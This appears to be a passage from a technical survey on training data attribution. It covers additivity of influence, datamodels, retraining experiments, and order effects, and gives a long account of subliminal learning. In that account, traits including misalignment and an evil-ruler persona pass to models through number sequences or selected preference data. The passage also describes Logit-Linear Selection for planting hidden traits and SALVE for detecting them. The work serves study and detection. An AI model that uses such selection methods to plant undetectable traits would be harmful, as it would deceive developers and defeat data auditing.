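Retraining without chosen groups of training examples tests additivity one group at a time. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate how much of a behaviour's variation no linear datamodel can explain, without having to fit one.

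Suppose that each example enters the training set independently with probability ½. Let x be +1 if example A is present and −1 if it is absent, and let x′ do the same for its copy A′. The redundant pair from the previous section then becomes

10·(A or A′) = 7.5 + 2.5x + 2.5x′ − 2.5xx′

Using +1 and −1 instead of the 1 and 0 of the multilinear expansion makes the terms uncorrelated, so the variance of the behaviour is the sum of their squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The variance is 6.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 18.75, and the pairwise term accounts for one third of it. The best linear datamodel omits only that term. It predicts 12.5 when both copies are present, 7.5 when one is and 2.5 when neither is, whereas the true values are 10, 10 and 0.

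Nobody can write out all the terms for a real dataset, but an experiment can measure their combined size at each order:

1. Draw a random training set.
2. Make a second one by leaving each example's status alone with probability ρ and redrawing it at random otherwise.
3. Train on both, multiply the two resulting behaviours together, and average over many such pairs.

The average, h(ρ), is the noise stability of the behaviour. It obeys

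h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where B₀ is the squared mean of the behaviour and each later B is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms with that many examples. A term with k examples shrinks by ρᵏ, because it contributes to the average only when all k keep their status. Terms with two or more examples therefore shrink by at least ρ². If the behaviour is nevertheless stable, such terms cannot be large:

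share missed by the best linear datamodel ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1)) / (1 − ρ²)

For the redundant pair, h(0) is 56.25 and h(1) is 75. A linear datamodel misses 6.25/75, or one twelfth. The bound gives one quarter at ρ = 0 and falls towards one sixth as ρ approaches 1, so it is always at least twice the true share. Saunshi and colleagues get a sharper estimate by measuring h at several values of ρ and fitting a polynomial to find B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from h(1) leaves the part that a linear datamodel misses, which in the example is 75 − 56.25 − 12.5 = 6.25. They prove that the number of training runs this takes depends on the precision required but not on the size of the dataset. Fitting a linear datamodel can take a number of runs that grows in proportion to the dataset.

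The method was tested on CIFAR-10, using networks trained on random halves of a pool of 10,000 images. For each of three values of ρ, the experimenters drew 600 pairs of training sets and trained ten networks on every set, 12,000 in all. The behaviour measured was the margin, the log of the ratio of the correct label's probability to that of its strongest rival. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated share missed by the linear fit was below 0.1. The fit was worst for images near the boundary between two labels.

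This is weaker support for additivity than it looks, because the share is a fraction of h(1), which includes the squared mean as well as the variance. In the redundant pair, an interaction accounts for a third of the variance but only a twelfth of h(1), so the pair would count as a good fit. Dividing by h(1) may also explain part of the trouble near the boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. The squared mean adds little to h(1) there, so any interaction makes up a larger fraction of it.

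### Why the unit of measurement matters

Whether influence is additive also depends on the scale researchers use to measure the behaviour. Suppose a model's log-odds of flattering the user start at −5, and each of twenty similar examples adds 0.5. With all twenty, the log-odds are 5, a probability of 99.3 percent. Removing one example lowers the probability by 0.43 percentage points, so the twenty separate effects add up to 8.6 points, but removing all twenty lowers it by 98.7 points. In log-odds, the separate effects add up to 10, which equals the effect of removing all twenty.

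Saunshi and colleagues analyse a case in which the model succeeds only if more than half of a set of related examples are present. When each example is present more than half the time, removing a fixed fraction of the set has a larger effect than the sum of the individual effects, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. They suggest that the original linear datamodels fitted so well partly because Ilyas and colleagues predicted margins, which do not level off as probabilities do.

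Studies of values usually report the share of answers that show some tendency. Because that share must stay between 0 and 100 percent, it will tend to look less additive than a log-probability would. Converting it to log-odds removes those limits but works poorly for the strongest tendencies. If a model flatters in 499 of 500 answers, judging a single answer differently would shift the estimated log-odds about one and a half times as much as one of the examples above.

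### Small random removals

The best evidence for additivity comes from experiments that remove very little data. In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated two sources of error that affect most influence functions. They fixed the starting parameters and the data order, so that runs differed only in which examples they used. They also differentiated backwards through the entire training run to compute the exact rate at which the final behaviour changes with each example's weight. Other methods approximate this rate from the finished model. MAGIC then adds up the rates, like any other additive method.

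When a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10 was removed, MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the better of two leading methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms.

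Because MAGIC is as additive as earlier methods, this result means that interactions between examples cannot explain why those methods failed on these tests. Their estimates for individual examples must have been poor, at least for the particular training run. A low correlation between summed scores and retraining results is therefore not evidence of non-additivity on its own.

A first-order approximation does well here because pairwise effects are small when few examples are removed, although they grow faster than first-order effects. Suppose that removing any one of 10,000 examples lowers the behaviour by 0.01, and that each pair removed together lowers it by a further 0.00001. Removing 100 examples then gives a first-order effect of 1.0 and a pairwise effect of about 0.05, while removing 2,000 gives about 20 for each. Ignoring the pairwise effect therefore misses about 5 percent of the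 total when 1 percent of the data is removed, and about half when 20 percent is removed. Real interactions have both signs and partly cancel, so accuracy usually declines more slowly than in this example. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed up to 20 percent of the data, and they attribute the fall to this kind of curvature.

Small random removals also rarely reveal redundancy. If A and A′ are each removed 1 percent of the time, their interaction accounts for 98 percent of the variance they cause. But both are removed in only one of every 10,000 runs, so that variance is just 0.01, compared with 18.75 when each is removed half the time. An ordinary additive example worth 3, also removed 1 percent of the time, contributes 0.09, nine times as much. For the twenty interchangeable examples of the previous section, lowering the removal rate from half to 1 percent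 reduces the chance of removing them all from about one in a million to one in 10⁴⁰.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights on the data changes the computed rates only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth without modification. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the data from those steps. Attributing each behaviour takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once, which is a lot for thousands of separate answers but modest for a single differentiable measure of some tendency.

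### Groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues chose groups that should be hard for an additive method. Each group contained a random training example and the examples to which the model gave the most similar outputs, usually 400 in total. They built 50 groups for each of six combinations of dataset and model, retrained from scratch without each group, and recorded the change in average test loss. On the image datasets, each group held less than 1 percent of the training data, about the same share as in the removals whose effects MAGIC predicted well.

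The correlation for summed influence ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero in the harder settings. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Adding the pairwise term κ, described in the previous section, raised the correlation by as much as 0.67 and gave the best result in all six settings.

The baseline's poor performance may come partly from inaccurate individual scores, since Heo and colleagues used an approximate Hessian for the neural networks. Those inaccuracies are less likely to explain the gain, because the corrected estimate uses the same approximations and differs only in the extra term. The measured values of κ also fit the theory, since on average they were highest for pairs of images from the same class and lowest for similar-looking images from different classes.

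An older correction, proposed by Basu, You and Feizi in 2020, did not help in the same way. It applies second-order terms to the shift in parameters, which Heo and colleagues deliberately left uncorrected. It gave unstable results in the six settings, and adding it to the new correction either changed little or substantially lowered the correlation. Basu and colleagues had themselves reported that it performed worse on non-linear models. These results are awkward for the theory, because the Newton step suggests that the shift in parameters is where simple models depart from additivity. Nobody seems to have a reliable correction for this shift in neural networks yet.

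The fine-tuning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows that ignoring interactions can make data selection worse than choosing at random. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, Heo and colleagues selected 5 percent for each of seven tasks, once by ordinary influence and once with the pairwise term added, keeping everything else the same. Average performance was 57.3 with ordinary influence, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the pairwise term. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the respective scores were 19.4, 46.8 and 52.7. In their smaller experiments, selection by ordinary influence went wrong because the examples with the highest individual scores came from only a few classes.

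The effect of removing a random group is much easier to predict. Koh and colleagues point out that removing even a sizeable random part of a large dataset should leave the fitted model close to where it was. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) used random groups of 1 to 30 percent of the data and found that summed influence already ranked them accurately. They instead measured the size of the errors using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions.

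Choi and colleagues were concerned that a sum can hide disagreement within a group. A total near zero may mean that no member matters, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel. The sum tended to have a larger error when the members' scores varied more. They first rescaled each group's total by a single factor to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed, which predicted the effects better than the plain sum. They then split each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and adjusted the weight of each cluster's contribution separately. This second step raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for a linear classifier of dogs and fish with 30 percent of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent removed.

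The gains from the second step are modest, and the test was lenient. Choi and colleagues compared their predictions with the proximal Bregman response instead of a retrained model. This response is the model we get by subtracting the group's loss while penalising changes to the original model's outputs and parameters. It stays near the trained model by design, and influence functions approximate it better than they approximate retraining. It leaves out whatever would change if the model had never seen the group.

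### Fitting interactions directly

The experiments so far correct an additive estimate. Heidari and colleagues instead fitted datamodels that can represent interactions, and compared them with linear ones on the same training runs. They built their main test task to contain strong interactions. A small language model receives a number and a chain of three named operations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3, and has to work out the result, which it can do only if its training data taught it what each name means. In every chain, the model learned two of the operations from removable groups of training examples, with three interchangeable groups for each operation. There were 24 groups in total, and Heidari and colleagues trained a new model for every subset they tested.

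| Datamodel | Error on unseen subsets, fitted to 512 runs | Fitted to 1,024 runs | Error in predicting the loss of an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Low-rank (tensor train) | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The first two columns of figures give a normalised squared error. The last gives the error, after fitting to 1,024 runs, in predicting how much the log-probability of the right answer changes when all three groups that teach one operation are removed. The tensor train is a chain-structured model related to the low-rank products in the previous section. With 1,024 runs, covering a tiny fraction of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, its error on unseen subsets was 89 percent lower than the linear datamodel's.

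Doubling the number of runs barely helped the linear datamodel, which suggests that it was limited by its linear form rather than by a shortage of data. A calculation based on the design lets us check this. Suppose that a chain is solved exactly when at least one of three groups is present for each of two operations, and that each group is present half the time. The single-group terms then account for exactly 40 percent of the variance, so even the best possible linear fit would miss 60 percent.

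In the table, the datamodel with pairs and triples also predicted random subsets about twice as well as the linear one, but it was worse at predicting what happens when an operation loses all its sources. Random subsets rarely remove all of an operation's sources, so a flexible model can fit them well and still extrapolate badly to that case. Researchers interested in deliberate removals therefore need to test them directly.

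Heidari and colleagues designed this task to be non-additive, so it is better evidence that their method works than of how common such interactions are. Their next experiment is more informative on that point. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different subsets of facts about sport and music, then predicted the outcomes for held-out subsets. The linear datamodel reached an R² of 0.579, and adding all pairs did not improve it (0.565). A low-rank datamodel reached 0.668, and an average of several reached 0.734.

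So interactions explain at least some of the 42 percent of variance that the linear datamodel missed in this setting. The rest could come from further interactions, chance differences between training runs, or having too few runs to fit the datamodel well. The pairwise model may have failed because the important interactions involve more than two units, or because there were too many pairs to estimate from the available runs.

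The gains did not appear in every experiment. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, RoBERTa, to sort news articles by topic, the best low-rank datamodel reduced the median error in estimated Shapley values only from 0.356 to 0.329 with 128 training runs. Simpler datamodels performed better over a range of budgets. The researchers had not expected a large benefit on this task, because classifying a news article does not require a model to combine separate facts.

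### From losses and facts to values

These experiments measured the loss on test examples, the margin of a label, accuracy on a task or the recall of facts, rather than a learned value. Additivity held up best for small random removals and worst for groups of similar examples and for tasks that combine several pieces of information, which suggests that these conditions matter. But we cannot tell from the results which of these cases a learned value resembles.

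Suppose a hundred interchangeable training documents encourage flattery, and a hundred test questions measure it. In the first case, the model flatters on question 1 if it is trained on at least one of the documents, on question 2 if it is trained on at least two, and so on. The effect on each question is all or nothing, but each added document raises the share of flattering answers by one percentage point, so influence on the overall tendency is additive. In the second case, the model flatters on every question if it is trained on at least fifty of the documents, and on none otherwise. Removing any one of the hundred then has no effect, and neither does removing any fifty, but removing fifty-one eliminates the flattery.

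Averaging over many questions therefore makes a value look additive if the questions tip at different points, but not if they tip together. They might well tip together if the model has learned a persona, because one change in the character could alter many answers at once. Researchers could test this by removing increasing amounts of the relevant data, retraining each time, and recording the answer to every question as well as the overall share. The retraining experiments on misalignment described in a later section come closest to this test.

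## Weak effects that add up across a dataset

A ranking can fail even when training examples do not interact at all. Suppose that a model shows some trait in 1 percent of its answers, and that developers fine-tune it on 10,000 examples. Each example raises the log-odds of the trait by 0.0005 regardless of the others, so influence is additive on that scale. One percent corresponds to log-odds of −4.60. Together the examples add 5, which brings the log-odds to 0.40 and the trait to about 60 percent of answers. Removing examples has these effects:

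| Examples removed | Log-odds | Answers that show the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% |
| Any 100 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Any 1,000 | −0.10 | 48% |
| Any 5,000 | −2.10 | 11% |
| All 10,000 | −4.60 | 1% |

A perfect attribution method would give every example the same score, 0.0005, so all the examples would tie in its ranking and researchers would find nothing with a removal test. Removing a single example lowers the rate by about 0.012 percentage points. To distinguish that drop from sampling noise, researchers would have to judge more than a hundred million answers from each of the two models. But removing any tenth of the data has an obvious effect.

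### The subliminal learning experiment

These numbers are invented, but a well-known experiment produced a trait from data in which nobody could see it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, worked as follows:

1. They gave a language model a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves owls. They called this model the teacher.
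2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discarded every reply that broke a strict format, which left nothing but numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student never saw the owl prompt.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" and counted how often it chose owls.

The student chose owls substantially more often than the original model did, and the same thing happened with other animals and with trees. A control student, trained on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt, provided a second baseline.

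The training data look unremarkable. In a replication, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), an owl-loving teacher received the numbers 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372 and continued with 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857. Training on such replies can still have a large effect. For *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained students on 10,000 such replies and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The original model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share reached 50.4 percent with the model's default system prompt and 97.9 percent with a different one. Those are the highest figures for each prompt, and the result depends heavily on the LoRA rank and other training settings, which a later section covers.

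Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. They also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

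Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed references to the trait. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. The transfer also failed between unrelated models. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model, but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. This dependence on the student model suggests that the numbers did not carry a meaning that any model could learn.

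The experiment does not show how the influence is distributed across the examples. A few unusual sequences could cause the whole effect, and a person reading them would not notice. The argument that many examples each contribute a small effect comes from a theory of why subliminal learning happens and from experiments based on that theory.

### The log-linear account

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose that subliminal learning follows from a simple regularity in the probabilities that language models assign to text. One of them set out the derivation in a lecture, recorded in notes by Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Let s be a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. The hypothesis is that

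log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

where φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the prompt and response, and the dot stands for their inner product. Imagine a table of log-probabilities with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and response. The hypothesis amounts to saying that the table has low rank, so that a modest number of dimensions, around 10,000, accounts for most of an astronomically large table. Earlier work by Golowich and colleagues found such structure in a range of modern models. It was absent before training and emerged during pretraining.

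A trait then becomes a direction. If s is the owl prompt and ∅ is an empty one, let

v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

The inner product of v with an example's vector tells us how much more likely the owl prompt makes that response:

v · ψ(p, r) ≈ log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

Fine-tuning on n examples raises the sum of their log-probabilities, with no system prompt present. Under the hypothesis, that sum is

φ(∅) · (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ)

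Shetty and colleagues also make the working assumption that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅) and leaves the ψ vectors in place. The model then shifts in a direction that depends on the sum of the example vectors. If this sum has a positive inner product with v, the model moves towards the position it would occupy with the owl prompt and begins to answer as if told to love owls. This inner product is the sum of the individual examples' inner products with v, so it can be large even if each of them is tiny.

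Number sequences from a teacher prompted to love owls meet this condition almost automatically. The teacher generated them under the owl prompt, so on average they are more likely with the prompt than without it, even if no sequence has anything to do with owls.

The account predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Aden-Ali and colleagues' theorem, which covers training on preference data (described below), guarantees only that the student's shift correlates with the shift the system prompt would have caused. The theorem also relies on the approximations above. Under them, though, influence is additive, because each example adds its own vector to the sum regardless of the other examples.

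### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

If the account is right, the data does not have to come from a teacher with the trait. Any large dataset should contain some examples that push a model slightly towards the trait and others that push it slightly away. Normally these effects cancel out, but somebody could select the examples that push towards the trait.

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 examples whose effects on a trait's log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.000285. The most favourable tenth has an average effect of 0.0005, so training on it adds 5 to the log-odds, as in the opening illustration. A random tenth would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.03 in either direction. Even the strongest example would add little more than 0.001.

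Aden-Ali and colleagues built a selection method on this idea, called Logit-Linear Selection. It works on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, and training teaches the model to favour the first over the second. Each pair gets the score

[log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

which measures how much the trait prompt s strengthens a model's preference for r⁺. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores. The same idea applies to ordinary fine-tuning data, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to work less well there, because such examples tend to be less diverse and all lean towards some other behaviour. The differences between preferred and rejected responses point in more varied directions.

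Shetty (2026), in the lecture slides *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes the experiments. The researchers scored Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants, with the model OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They kept the top tenth, removed examples directly related to the trait, and trained on the rest without any system prompt. They tried three kinds of trait:

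- For a love of some animal, they removed every example that mentioned it. One model trained this way, asked to explain budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.
- For a habit of answering in another language, they kept only examples in English. In one case the trained model answered in Spanish.
- For the persona of an evil ruler, one trained model, asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as king, proposed to punish dissent harshly and rewrite public narratives.

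These effects carried over to other models, unlike those of the number sequences. The conference abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same selected subset worked across models with different architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found the same for two other traits, sycophancy and misalignment. For each trait, they used a model with only 1 billion parameters to select 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on the selection. The models showed more of the intended trait than they did before training or after training on random pairs.

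The log-linear account predicts such transfer if different models have similar ψ vectors, but then it has to explain why number sequences do not transfer. Plausibly, the sequences carry mainly one model's quirks, whereas preference data consist of prose that all models process in much the same way. That explanation weakens the claim that the selected data are unrelated to the trait. Removing every mention of elephants removes an obvious cue, but pairs selected for an evil ruler could still favour slightly harsher answers, and a very patient reader might notice the pattern. These experiments may therefore partly show ordinary learning from a faint but meaningful signal. The signal is still spread across thousands of examples, which is what matters for attribution.

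### Rival explanations of subliminal learning

The log-linear account treats a model as a table of probabilities and doesn't explain what happens inside it. Other explanations start from particular tokens, the model's internal activity or the geometry of gradients, and several could be true at once.

Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation called token entanglement. A model has far fewer internal dimensions than tokens, so it cannot adjust the probability of every token independently. Raising the probability of "owl" might also raise that of a number such as 087, and training on the number would then raise the probability of "owl". This explanation has not held up well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data and the trait still transferred. The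 paper also notes that a student that prefers cats never names cats as its least favourite animal, as it might if training had only made the word more likely.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. These make up a small fraction of the data, but according to Nief and colleagues, masking them during training eliminates the effect. If so, influence is concentrated within each sequence, even if it is spread thinly across sequences, and scoring tokens could reveal more than scoring whole examples. Nief and colleagues also found that randomness in generating the data affects the result much more than randomness in training. If thousands of independent examples contributed about equally, two datasets from the same teacher should have almost the same total effect, so influence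 may be less evenly distributed than in the opening illustration.

Blank and colleagues offer a mechanism for how the student acquires the trait. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text, in order to shift its behaviour. In their account, the owl prompt acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a similar vector. They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference in activations with and without the trait prompt, and then intervened at both ends:

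- Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the teacher still had its prompt.
- Giving a teacher the vector but no trait prompt produced numbers that did transfer the trait.
- Undoing the student's change along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a trait better when its vector worked better added directly to the model, with a correlation of 0.75. The four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all. Blank and colleagues also found that the gradients on the teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component along the vector. With a suitable optimizer, this component accumulates over training, just as weak effects add up in the log-linear account. They do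 not claim a complete explanation, because the vector reproduces only part of the effect in some settings.

Hadley and Gultepe found evidence against this account. When they trained a steering vector directly on numbers from a prompted teacher, the trait did not reliably transfer, though it did when the teacher had been steered. The studies used different models and constructed their vectors from different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe favour the explanation that accidental connections in the teacher's weights link the trait to particular numbers, and that the student shares these connections because it started from the same weights. When they added the same random noise to teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If the links were meaningful, the noise should have weakened them.

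This explanation also gives no reason to expect similar traits to leave similar traces, so numbers from a teacher that loves lions need not resemble those from one that loves tigers. However, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related traits formed clusters. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits, such as favourite colours, and measured how the probability of each of the 30 answers changed. Data from a teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise "green" more than "emerald". They also tested several explanations against the measured transfer between traits in twelve settings. Two measures based on entangled tokens correlated with transfer at −0.13 to 0.44. The similarity of the shifts that two traits caused in the teacher's output correlated more strongly, at 0.28 to 0.72, and the effect of adding the teacher's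 steering vector did best, at 0.35 to 0.81.

A kernel account explains why steps on unrelated data should help at all. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, study a small network that recognises handwritten digits and also has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student copies only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, and nevertheless learns to recognise digits. In the simplest case, teacher and student start from the same parameters and each takes one step. The student's scores for the ten digits then change by approximately

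η η_T M Mᵀ g

where g is the direction in which the teacher's digit scores needed to move, η and η_T are the two step sizes, and M measures how far the digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same parameters. The inner product of this change with g is η η_T ‖Mᵀg‖², which is never negative. The step can therefore help the student or leave it where it was, but to a first approximation it cannot push against what the teacher learned. That is why many small steps on noise can add up instead of cancelling.

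Cloud and colleagues had already proved a related result: if the student and teacher began with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Both results are consistent with the finding that number sequences don't transfer traits between unrelated models. But real training takes many steps, which breaks the exact symmetry. Li, Ying and colleagues also tested their predictions only on the digit network, not on language models.

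### Testing for a known trait and searching for an unknown one

Reading the highest-ranked examples fails in these cases because a person cannot see anything about owls in a number sequence. Scoring can still be useful because it can rely on a model's probabilities rather than on what a reader can see. Logit-Linear Selection ranks examples by such a score, and training on the highest-ranked ones produces the trait. A developer who suspected that a dataset taught a love of owls could compute a similar score for every example and add up the results.

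But the developer has to suspect owls first. Hadley and Gultepe ran into this problem when they averaged the gradients of an untrained student over data from steered teachers. In one of their two models, the average clearly lined up with the vector for the teacher's animal. The match was weaker in the other model, and the method failed for prompted teachers in both. Even in the successful cases, they doubt they could have identified the animal without the right vectors to compare against.

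It is also easy to test for the wrong trait. Of the 900 students that Zhao and Zhong evaluated, 678 gained more on some other trait than on the teacher's own. The teacher's trait gained the most in about a quarter of cases, far more often than the one in thirty expected by chance. But testing the emerald teacher's student only for emerald would have missed its larger gain on green.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method called SALVE that does not require a guess. It searches for the system prompt that makes the whole dataset most likely. In theory, no prompt fits the data better on average than the one the teacher actually had, and under mild conditions no other prompt fits equally well. The difference can be considerable. For numbers from animal-loving teachers, the true prompt gave an average loss of 0.410, compared with 0.516 for the model's default prompt. The difficulty is to find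 the true prompt among all possible texts, which SALVE attempts in three steps:

1. It keeps the model fixed and uses gradient descent to find a soft prompt, a sequence of 128 vectors that takes the place of a written system prompt and lowers the loss on the data.
2. It asks the model to write out its system prompt in words.
3. It builds the written prompt one sentence at a time. In each round it tests 64 candidates on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

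Hu, Koyejo and Potts ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets of numbers, generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words, succeeded in 17. Seven other prompt-search methods never succeeded, though some found gibberish strings that fitted the data better than the default prompt did.

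SALVE often recovered the trait even from data that had hardly any effect on the student. The two Llama models in the study barely changed after ordinary fine-tuning on the numbers, even though the numbers contained information about the trait. Changing the training method then brought out the trait in both models. A dataset can therefore contain a signal that a particular model doesn't learn from ordinary fine-tuning.

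The method also worked on the preference data selected for sycophancy and misalignment. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs found a prompt from which a separate language model could usually infer the trait. One such prompt told the model that its "sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others". Random preference data almost always led to generic prompts. The recovered prompts can include invented details. One from the sycophancy data said the assistant would give only compliments, but then said it was very judgmental about carbs.

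Researchers planted the hidden trait in each of these datasets, usually with a single prompt. A dataset for training a commercial assistant may push a model in many directions at once, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts caution that one prompt may capture only the most prominent of them. SALVE also describes the dataset as a whole, so a developer who uses it to find an unwanted trait still does not know which examples to delete. If the influence is spread as evenly as in the opening illustration, deleting a small set of examples would not remove the trait.

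## How an example's influence depends on when it is seen

Models are trained on examples in sequence, and the same example can have a larger, smaller or even opposite effect depending on when it appears. The arguments so far have considered only which examples are in the dataset, not their order.

### Two examples in two orders

Suppose that a model is a single number θ, which starts at 0. The loss on an example z is (θ − z)²/2, and the step size is 0.5. The gradient is θ − z, so each training step moves θ halfway towards the example. The model sees two examples, 4 and 0, once each:

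| Order | θ after step 1 | θ after step 2 | Final θ without the 4 | Effect of removing the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, then 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing the 4 has twice the effect when it comes last, because no later step pulls θ away from it.

If the model instead cycled through both examples many times with a very small step size, θ would settle close to 2 in either order. Classical attribution scores assume training of this kind. Influence functions assume that training always reaches the single minimum mentioned earlier, so the order of examples does not affect the result. Language models do not meet this condition, and as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, they are often trained on each text only once.

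An influence function gives misleading answers for the two-step example. Calculated at the final θ, it predicts an effect of −1.5 when the 4 comes first and −1 when it comes last, although the 4 actually has a larger effect when it comes last. This happens because the formula uses the gradient for the 4 at the end of training, which is larger when θ has since moved away from 4.

Influence functions also give identical examples identical scores, even when their effects differ, because the examples have the same gradient at the final θ. If the sequence is 4, 0, 4, then θ moves to 2, 1 and finally 2.5. Removing the first 4 lowers the final value by 0.5, while removing the second lowers it by 1.5.

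### Leaving an example out of one step

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the order, building on a 2019 definition by Hara and colleagues. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect of an example z at step s is

f(final model if step s had omitted z) − f(actual final model)

where the starting parameters and all the other batches stay the same. In the two-step example, this is the last column of the table. Direct measurement is again too expensive, so researchers approximate the effect by following a small change through the later steps:

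1. At step s, the example moved the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size. Without it, the parameters would have differed by δ = η∇L(z, θ).
2. At the next step, the two versions of the model have slightly different gradients. The difference is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch.
3. That step therefore changes the gap between the two versions from δ to δ − ηHδ, which equals (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix.
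4. The same happens at every later step, so the gap at the end of training is the original δ multiplied by one such factor for each step.

Multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour gives the predicted effect:

∇f(θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) · η_s∇L(z, θ_s)

Here T is the total number of steps, and the subscripts show each quantity's step. In the two-step example, H is 1, so each later step halves the gap. A 4 in first place starts with 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, which the one later step reduces to −1, while a 4 in last place keeps the full −2. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but in a neural network it is a first-order approximation.

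The product also shows where the inverse Hessian in an influence function comes from. Suppose that nobody knows when the model saw z, and that the parameters, Hessian and step size barely change during training. Averaging over all the possible positions then involves the sum

η(I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …) = H⁻¹

In the example, this is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1. Wang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, an influence function approximates the example's average effect over all positions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude, without assuming a single minimum, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a sufficiently long training run. An influence function can therefore estimate an example's average effect reasonably well and still be wrong about the run that produced a particular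 model.

Removing an example can also change how much results vary between runs, which an average doesn't show. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. If some training text affected a value in this way, removing it would make the value less predictable from run to run without changing it much on average.

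### How later data shrink an earlier influence

Everything in the formula except ∇f can be computed without choosing a behaviour. Wang and colleagues call this part the data value embedding of the example. Once it is stored, the example's score for any new question is a single dot product. To compute the embeddings, they approximate each Hessian by products of gradients, which gives a recursive form:

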